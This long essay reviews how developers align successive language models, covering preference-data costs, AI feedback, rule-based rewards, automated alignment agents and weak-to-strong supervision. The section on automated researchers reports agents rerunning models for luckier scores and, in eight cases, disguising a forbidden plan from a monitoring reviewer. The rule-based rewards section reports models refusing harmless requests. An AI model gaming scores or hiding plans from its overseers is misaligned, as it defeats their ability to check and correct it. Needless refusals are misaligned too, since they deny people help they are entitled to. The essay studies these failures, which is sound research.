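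The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. NVIDIA built its best reward models on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was not one of the 17, yet those reward models scored about ten percentage points above the previous best on two benchmarks. A company can therefore use comparisons of other models' answers to train a reward model that does well on benchmarks, though, as with RewardBench 2, that reward model may still be a poor training target. Wang and colleagues also show how quickly such data becomes outdated. By their May 2025 standards, Anthropic's 2022 collection used mostly simple prompts and answers from a narrow selection of relatively weak models.

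### What a comparison costs

In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs from $1 to over $10, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. AfterQuery, which sells human data, gives a price of several dollars per high-quality comparison on an undated page of its website.

Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons would have cost between $1.4 million and $14.2 million at $1 to $10 each, while the same number of AI labels would have cost less than $14,200. HelpSteer3 has three to five judgments per pair, or between 121,000 and 202,000 in total, which would have cost roughly $120,000 to $2 million at the same prices. The cost was probably nearer the top of that range because the annotators included specialists. Interconnects estimated in 2024 that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for the final Llama 3 model alone.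 That estimate is partly an extrapolation from Llama 2 and partly rumour, so it does not independently confirm the price range.

OpenAI argued in 2022 that alignment cost little compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI said the whole effort, including data collection and experiments, cost a fraction of what it spent on GPT-3.

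Llama 2's comparisons, by contrast, would have cost twice as much as its pretraining at the upper end of Lambert's range. Meta used about 3.3 million GPU-hours to pretrain the whole family, which would cost $6.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But a developer does not need more comparisons just because it pretrains a bigger model. Pretraining with a hundred times the GPU time would cost $660 million at the same rate, and 1.4 million ordinary preference comparisons at $10 each would add about 2%.

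### From rating answers to writing tests

Models first began to replace people in writing example answers. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written, so they stopped collecting examples and put the effort into comparisons. By Llama 3, models had written most of Meta's fine-tuning data. Lambert thinks distilled answers are now better than what most human writers can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

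By 2025 and 2026, much of the human work had moved to tasks that models still do unreliably. Experts write difficult problems and, for each one, a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. Some also help build practice environments, such as a simulated office or a software project, where a model attempts a job and a program or another model grades the result.

Pay has risen with the expertise required. PYMNTS, a business news site, relayed a 2026 Bloomberg report that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. It also reported that experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a start-up called Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to produce training data for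 AI companies. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, which an attorney at the top advertised rate would earn in 20 minutes. Most contractors must therefore work short hours, earn far less than the advertised maximum, or both.

Rubrics can be cheaper than comparisons despite these rates. Suppose a lawyer charging $400 an hour spends two hours writing a contract-review task and its rubric. If a model then grades 10,000 attempts at a cent each, the total cost is $900, or nine cents an attempt. On Lambert's figures, 10,000 human comparisons would cost at least $10,000. The supplier's margin would narrow the gap but not close it.

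The lawyer's task might also stay useful for longer than a comparison, because it does not depend on any particular model's answers. A developer could reuse it for the next generation, until it becomes too easy or models learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the job well. If most human input now takes this form, a new generation needs new tasks mainly because the old ones have become easy, and less because the old feedback was about the previous model's phrasing and errors.

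The suppliers have grown quickly. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. AfterQuery claims annualized revenue above $100 million.

Zhu and Kang compared the main suppliers' combined estimated revenue for 2024 with the compute cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute. The method exaggerates the ratio because suppliers' revenue includes work unrelated to those models and the compute figure leaves out experiments and infrastructure, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge.

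Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor. That figure is unlikely to describe the whole industry, because dividing Scale AI's 2024 revenue alone by 88 gives about $10 million, which is implausibly small as a 2023 base. One of their examples is SkyRL-SQL, a database-query model whose 600 annotations cost an estimated $60,000, compared with $360 for training compute. That ratio is possible because someone else had already paid to pretrain the model. The example shows that expert data can be most of the cost of improving an existing model, which matters more for derivative models than for flagships.

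### Who can afford fresh feedback

According to Lambert, a small preference-data contract costs around $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries for about six weeks. Most university groups and small start-ups cannot afford that. A well-funded company could, and could perhaps even pay the few million dollars that a dataset the size of Llama 2's might cost, but Lambert thinks few organisations have the time and expertise to make full use of such data.

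His account of buying it explains why. Suppliers cannot meet demand, so they favour customers with large budgets or influential names. Buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. They have to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones, while they and the supplier refine the instructions, and they hope the model improves by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training pipeline is not ready by then may spend the final weeks paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert adds that some suppliers delivered what they had agreed to only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

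A developer also needs compute to keep feedback current. It has to run its latest models for the annotators, usually several variants at once, and train a new reward model and policy between rounds. Only organisations that can pretrain a flagship model have a new flagship's answers to collect feedback on. For them, access to experts and the ability to use the data in time probably matter more than the price of a comparison. Among other developers, the smallest can't afford the feedback, and many of the rest lack the organisation for it.

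Many newer teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Lambert attributes this choice to the cost and difficulty of collecting human data, so it is weak evidence that smaller models inherit their alignment and need no fresh feedback.

### Feedback for capability and feedback for alignment

Much of the money spent on human data buys capability, so heavy spending does not show that alignment needs human feedback at every generation. A physicist who writes a hard problem with a checkable answer is teaching the model physics, while a rater who prefers the warmer reply to a nervous speaker is teaching it how to treat a user. Many cases are mixed. For example, a lawyer's rubric might reward both a correct reading of a contract and a frank warning that the client needs a solicitor.

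On the published record, developers spent most of their early feedback on helpfulness, which is also part of alignment. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. About 44,000 of Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons concerned harmlessness, and none of the 22,000 from its weekly updates did. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2 but published only a combined total. Its breakdown for Llama 3 is 82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages, with no separate category for safety. NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers from HelpSteer3.

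Safety may therefore need a fairly small share of the feedback, but only if developers ask raters the right question. Anthropic had asked its workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two answers. The preference model learnt what to avoid, but it was trained on few examples of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the user out of it, so simple refusals were enough to score well. In later work, Anthropic planned to have workers choose the best answer instead. It needed these new judgments because it had asked the wrong question, and it would have needed them even if the model had stayed the same.

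## Whether an older model's judgments can replace human feedback

Anthropic's harmlessness labels had taught its assistant to be evasive, and getting better labels would have meant going back to the workers. Before the end of 2022, the company tried having a model do the labelling instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives speed as one of the reasons, because a developer can then change the objective without collecting new human labels. If that worked for every objective and every new model, the premise that nothing can fully replace people would be false.

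### How a model takes over the labelling

Constitutional AI starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, so it would help with nearly anything. Anthropic gives it a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. Anthropic then tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model writes that such hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the plan. Anthropic includes only the prompt and the rewritten answer in the training data.

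Bai and colleagues wrote 16 versions of these instructions, which they call principles, and drew one at random for each rewrite. They ran four rounds of rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the rewrites, together with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

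The fine-tuned model next writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chooses between them. The feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle from another set of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic takes the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next token and scales them to sum to one. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is a 75% preference for A. Anthropic mixed the 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before. According to Lambert, the company uses the method for its Claude models.

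At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found models trained on AI labels less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the AI-labelled models almost never dodged a question. The test favoured the AI labels, though. The human labels dated from when workers rewarded evasive answers, but for the test Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The two sets of labels therefore differed in the instructions behind them as well as in whether a model or people produced them.

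Anthropic had still used human feedback to train for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) replaced that too, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel existing collections of human comparisons, including Anthropic's. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a copy of the same small model, and asked people to judge the results.

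For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to a supervised fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for AI labels and 64% for human labels. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when people compared the two models directly, they preferred each about equally often. For harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels, and 64% from the baseline.

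The judge in this experiment was much larger than the model in training, which is the opposite of an older model judging its successor. A judge the same size as the trained model came closer to that situation. People preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger judge, and the difference could be chance. In another variant the team dropped the reward model and had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint that training started from, and people still preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time.

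Direct scoring evidently does not remove the problem of a reward model going stale. Lee and colleagues argue that it does, because the judge never learnt from the policy's early answers. But Ye and Benton's unassisted grader also scored answers directly, and quality began to fall within a few hundred steps.

Larger judges agreed with people more often. PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice on 78.0% of summary pairs, the Small version on 73.8% and the Extra-Small version on 62.7%. Earlier researchers had estimated that human raters agreed with each other on 73–77% of such pairs. The largest judge did at least as well, but on easier pairs, because Lee and colleagues had kept only those on which the human rater was confident.

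### From a principle to a checklist

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) object that broad principles leave the judge to decide what counts as harmful. They split a safety policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. Rules then rank the combinations of these statements. If the model should refuse a request, a brief apology and a plain refusal rank highest, a refusal with a lecture ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks last. If the request is harmless, refusing ranks last.

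During reinforcement learning, a grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. Suppose a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives 2 points to a full answer to a dangerous request and 0 to a polite refusal. With a weight of −3 on complying and +1 on refusing, the totals become −1 and 1, so the refusal wins.

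To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, then adjusted the weights until better answers scored higher than worse ones by a set margin. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

People supplied the policy and 518 labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, OpenAI had annotators rate answers to the same safety prompts. These annotators knew the policy and had done similar work for months. The table gives the results from the team's own researchers, who judged the finished models without knowing which was which.

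| Training data or reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model had the best combined score because the model trained on human safety labels refused too many harmless requests. But the model trained on human labels was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 99.8% of its answers were free of disallowed content by an automated measure, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based model. A developer who worries more about harmful answers than needless refusals could reasonably choose human labels.

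The human labels had to be corrected. In the first run, the model refused every harmless request in the test set because annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals. In another experiment, some annotators favoured replies that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

Mu and colleagues also tried the rules with old data, the situation a developer faces with a new generation. They added the rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, which had produced a model that refused too much. Safety improved and needless refusals fell by 10%, without anyone relabelling the old data.

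### Noise, bias and mixed labelling

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. A developer can average out noise by collecting several ratings of each comparison. If raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But if an AI judge favours long answers, asking it 25 times repeats the same error, and reinforcement learning will exploit that bias.

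Lambert notes research showing that AI judges are inconsistent and tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. Lee and colleagues also found that the order of the two answers affected the judge's choice, especially with small judges, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to correct and, like a reward model's family bias, could pull a new model towards its predecessor's style.

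The rule of thumb overrates human raters a little. Anthropic's workers who rewarded evasion and OpenAI's annotators who favoured the American hotline were biased, and hiring more raters from the same pool would not have helped. Some of the apparent noise is also real disagreement. According to the abstract of a talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, much of the divergence between annotators comes from different viewpoints rather than mistakes. A single AI judge's labels may be more consistent partly because they don't reflect those differences.

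A developer can also combine the two sources. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides which comparisons people should label. They collected 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any given mixture of the two. The system chose the mixture with the best predicted performance, which produced better reward models than either source alone. The approach also worked on three other datasets, where they simulated the collection of human labels.

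The comparisons where human labels helped included prompts with a moderate safety concern or moderately complex intent. An AI judge presumably has little trouble with plainly dangerous or plainly harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues had combined human and AI labels without selecting which comparisons people should label, and found no improvement over human labels alone. Which cases people label may therefore matter more than how many they label.

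Hard cases could, however, go to a strong AI judge instead of to people. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that reward models trained on human preferences do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Strong AI judges that reason before deciding do better without extra training, but they cost too much to run on every answer. As the title suggests, they would use the strong judge only when the reward model is uncertain. A developer with a new model and an old reward model could do this instead of buying fresh human labels.

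According to Lambert, the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic comparisons find AI labels about as good. He suggests the advantage may come from the companies' prompts or from signals in users' behaviour as much as from the labels. He also says no study has found the best balance of human and AI feedback across different kinds of task.

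### When the human input is a text

Both Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the human contribution to safety training in these experiments without eliminating it.

| Experiment | What people supplied for safety | What models supplied for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 2 sets of 16 principles, a few worked examples and 42,496 prompts | 140,335 prompts, 4 rewrites of each answer and 182,831 comparisons |
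| Rule-based rewards | a written policy and 518 labelled answers | about 27,000 example answers and all the grades during training |

Both companies continued to use human comparisons for helpfulness. Writing the policy can also take a good deal of work that is easy to overlook. Mu and colleagues assume that the people with a stake in the rules have already agreed on them. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group should redevelop them.

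OpenAI's Model Spec is a much fuller document of this kind. OpenAI says models should follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A preamble helps when it is unclear how the rules apply. But a developer could not turn the whole document into grading criteria, because in some passages OpenAI makes commitments about what it intends in training and how it will deploy its models.

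Writing down a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. In earlier generations, reasoning models such as o3 complied distinctly better than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI expected its newer models to score somewhat higher because it had changed the Spec since training the older ones, but it believes the scores also reflect real progress in alignment.

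An older model used as a judge would also have learnt the old rules. The developer can put the new rules in the judge's instructions, as Anthropic did with its principles, but earlier training might still affect the judge's choices. Choosing a judge without much safety training may help. Mu and colleagues used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

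Whether rewriting the principles counts as fresh human feedback depends partly on why people rewrote them. A change made for the new model counts, such as OpenAI's switch to safe completions for GPT-5. But if a company changes a rule because the law changed or users complained, that doesn't count, because the old model would have needed the same change.

Other revisions were prompted by the model's own behavior. Bai and colleagues found that with too much training, their model became harsh or added stock phrases, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". In response, they rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. This was feedback on a new model in the usual sense, although it consisted of a few sentences instead of thousands of comparisons.

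Revising a text costs far less than collecting a new preference dataset, even if experts have to argue over the wording, and smaller developers can copy any text that a company publishes. If each generation needed only such revisions from humans, the need for human input would not explain why alignment is limited to a few large companies. Those companies would still have better access to judges capable of applying the text and to the compute to run them.

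### Agents that choose the training method

Automated researchers could take over more of the process, including the choice of what to train on. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an earlier agent reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human intervention.

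For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model that showed it clearly. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance the method closed, so raising a benchmark result from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The team combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall.

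The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model rejected methods that trained on a stronger model's answers. An agent therefore could not simply pass Claude's behaviour on to the small model. In most methods, the training data came from the small model's own answers.

For each of the ten failures, the best method improved on the original model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

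The team also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

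This comparison heavily favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues say it should not be treated as a direct one. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and reporting the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates their performance. A separate experiment better tests whether human guidance helps. In it, 30 sets of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

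The team then tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through initial supervised training with some alignment data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the researcher was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, which could only create training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution brought the early version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while Llama 2 needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

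Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an older model aligning a newer one, but the two models were not a generation apart. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Sonnet 5 also optimised against the same kind of audit that provided the final score, so the 65% figure may be too favourable. The team did not test whether the improvement would persist after the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a flagship model normally goes through.

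As a side effect, the small models also got worse at following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The capability check let these methods through because its samples were too small to detect anything but a large drop. The monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The study reported no methods from the cheating attempts.

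People still had to choose the failures and the benchmarks. The team read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. Chen and colleagues say benchmarks need to be selected for each model because the tasks become easier as models improve. Each generation would therefore still require some human work, even if people never compared two of the new model's answers.

### Faults that first appear in the new model

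In all these experiments, people already knew which faults to look for. A model from the previous generation might miss faults that only its successor can produce, either because it cannot recognise them or because nobody has told it what to look for.

Mu and colleagues provide some evidence on recognition. Their largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 94% of the yes-or-no statements correctly. A grader trained with about 0.5% as much compute got 75% right, and one with 0.1% got 68%. The smallest, with 0.001%, got 44%, which is worse than chance.

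They also used graders of different sizes to train a model of the 0.5% size. Two of the graders were weaker than that model, one with about a fifth of its training compute and the other with about a five-hundredth. OpenAI usually increases training compute about a hundredfold between whole-number generations, which falls between these two gaps. The trained model stayed about as safe with weaker graders, but it refused more harmless requests.

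Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, however, while a persuasive but flawed argument or a subtle bug in a long program could be much harder for an older model to spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that models that share weights, data and training methods tend to make similar errors. If this is right, an older model from the same company may be poor at finding its successor's errors, because it is weaker and may share some of them.

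One reply is that judges improve along with the models they judge, so a developer need not rely on an older judge. Bai and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 438 comparisons, about half of which they had written to be harder than an earlier set. Larger models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest or harmless answer, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Lee and colleagues' experiment also supports this reply, because a model improved while acting as its own judge.

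According to Bai and colleagues, supervision by AI requires a judge whose ability keeps pace with the model's and that remains aligned with what people intend. Using the new model as the judge meets the first requirement but makes the second harder to check. If the new model has learnt to present guesses as facts, it may also give high scores to answers that do so. An older model may be less likely to share a new fault but also less able to detect it.

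Human raters would not necessarily do better, because they also found answers harder to compare as models improved. Fresh comparisons from people will not fix flaws that they cannot see either.

Even a capable judge may lack instructions to look for a new fault. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, which would leave their agents with nothing to optimise against. Their automated audits could invent new scenarios, but each audit started from a written description of the failure. When a fault first appears in a new model, someone has to notice it before anyone can write that description.

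## Whether a weaker supervisor is enough for a stronger model

An older model that labels data for its successor will get some labels wrong. The successor might copy those mistakes, or it might learn the rule behind the labels and apply it better than the older model can. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization, and their 2023 experiments started research on it. If it happened reliably for the judgments that matter in alignment, a developer could train each new flagship model on its predecessor's labels.

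### Training a large model on a small model's labels

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The smaller models had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The team labeled them by size, for example "GPT-2-level", but they were not the original GPT-2 or GPT-3. OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase in compute between generations covers two of the seven orders.

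For each task, the team compared three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model that they fine-tuned on correct labels, using half of the training data.
2. The strong student is a large model that they fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels for the other half.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

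They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means weak labels were as good as correct ones, a PGR of 0 means the student did only as well as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

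The team hoped that a student trained to reproduce flawed labels would not end up with the same flaws, because a large pretrained model has already learnt a good deal about the task. A model that can write complicated code has probably learnt to tell whether code does what the user asked for, so the supervisor only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use.

### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

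The team tested this on 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and on the human comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | above 20% even across very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | a confidence term, which raised the PGR to nearly 80% across the largest gap |
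| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% across small gaps | bootstrapping through intermediate models |
| ChatGPT preferences | usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | extra pretraining on the chat data, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

On the language datasets, larger students recovered more of the gap, but on chess they recovered less under the same supervisor. Some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse at the chess puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data had included chess games, and the poor labels evidently damaged an ability the models already had.

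The ChatGPT result is the most relevant to alignment because the student becomes a reward model. It was poor even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size, the case that matters for successive flagships. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale badly to models smarter than their supervisors. They could not explain why the language and preference results differed.

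Their test also stopped at measuring how accurately the student predicted preferences. They did not train a policy against it, which is the step where the earlier experiments on reward models found most of the problems. On RewardBench 2, the reward models with the highest scores were the worst training targets, so even a high PGR on preferences would not show whether the reward model stays reliable when a policy is trained against it. The team listed this as future work.

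### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning trains the student to agree with its supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) on the ChatGPT data and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

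The confidence term gives the student's own opinion some weight. The training target for each question becomes

(1 − α) · (supervisor's probability) + α · (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance that an answer is correct and the student gives 80%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value the team used for the largest students, the student's estimate is rounded to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, close to the student's original estimate. The team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor had most influence at the start.

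With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two were close in size, it helped little or slightly hurt performance. The rounding also relied on knowing the balance of right and wrong answers, since the team set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as correct. They consider that approach practical only for questions with a few possible answers, which excludes most of what people ask an assistant.

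On the ChatGPT data, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, good and bad, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. Combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, this brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%. Finding that moment again required correct labels, and people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have picked up some of their quality indirectly.

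### One generation at a time

In bootstrapping, each model labels data for the next larger one, a process Burns and Izmailov later described for the GPT series. On the chess puzzles, the team trained models of two intermediate sizes before the final student, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had leveled off with a single large jump.

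Breaking a large jump into small ones helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT preferences. This fits the earlier results, because the method helps only if small jumps work better than large ones, as they did on chess. On the preference data, the students recovered little across gaps of any size.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide a more recent check on the size of the gap. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under two supervisors, the original GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of three public datasets, on science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (CosmosQA). These are the results with plain fine-tuning:

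| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen 1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen 1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen 1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |

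The student was always 9 to 15 points more accurate when its supervisor was closer to it in ability, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) was clearly higher only on BoolQ. Developers care about accuracy, so the closer supervisor is the better choice, but most of its benefit comes from its own ability rather than from the student learning more efficiently across a small gap. The confidence term made the GPT-2-supervised student worse than GPT-2 itself on BoolQ, with a PGR of −11%.

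Lang and colleagues' own method trains the student to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly. If it estimates that it can, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, averaged with the labels of similar questions. The method raised the PGR on all three tasks, and here the nearer supervisor did give a higher PGR on each of them (71%, 41% and 45%, against 65%, 15% and 35% with GPT-2). Teaching the student to estimate when it can answer requires questions with correct answers, but these can come from other datasets, so the method reuses old human input.

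### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data that it had learnt from. A real predecessor would have to label new kinds of answers from a new flagship, often on new kinds of task. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a change in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their supervisor had learnt to classify ordinary photographs and then had to label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student ended up worse than its supervisor.

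In a test closer to alignment, they also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness comparisons, then used it to judge harmlessness for a 7-billion-parameter student. An older model is in roughly the same position when its developer has since written new rules about refusals.

Their remedy, RAVEN, replaces the single supervisor with several. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, and training then adjusts the weight given to each supervisor's labels. In most cases the supervisor that was best on the new data ended up with the highest weight, even though the training had no correct labels to identify it. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33% on preference alignment and by more than 50% on image and text classification. A company could use several of its older models as the supervisors. But weighting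 helps only if at least one supervisor is right where the others are wrong, and models from one company may well make the same mistakes.

Training data can also differ from test data in difficulty. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only, then tested them on puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2,000 or more. The models did about as well on these hard puzzles as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The labels were all correct, so the problem was that they covered only easy puzzles. Stored feedback from an earlier generation may have the same weakness, since people gave it on prompts that suited a less capable model.

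### Limits that more labels do not remove

A developer could have the strong model improve the weak model's labels before training on them, a method called label refinement. The strong model reads several examples labelled by the weak model, infers the task, and writes new labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies this method with a mathematical model in which a language model has several "concepts", or ways of responding, and alignment changes only how often it uses each one.

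Suppose a developer always wants a model to explain why it declines a dangerous request, but the weak model's examples are sloppy enough that the strong model takes flat refusal to be the desired response 10% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels will be flat refusals, however many prompts are refined. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, this kind of error persists under both refinement and direct training on weak labels. They also describe a procedure that would remove it, but call it idealised and perhaps impractical for real tasks.

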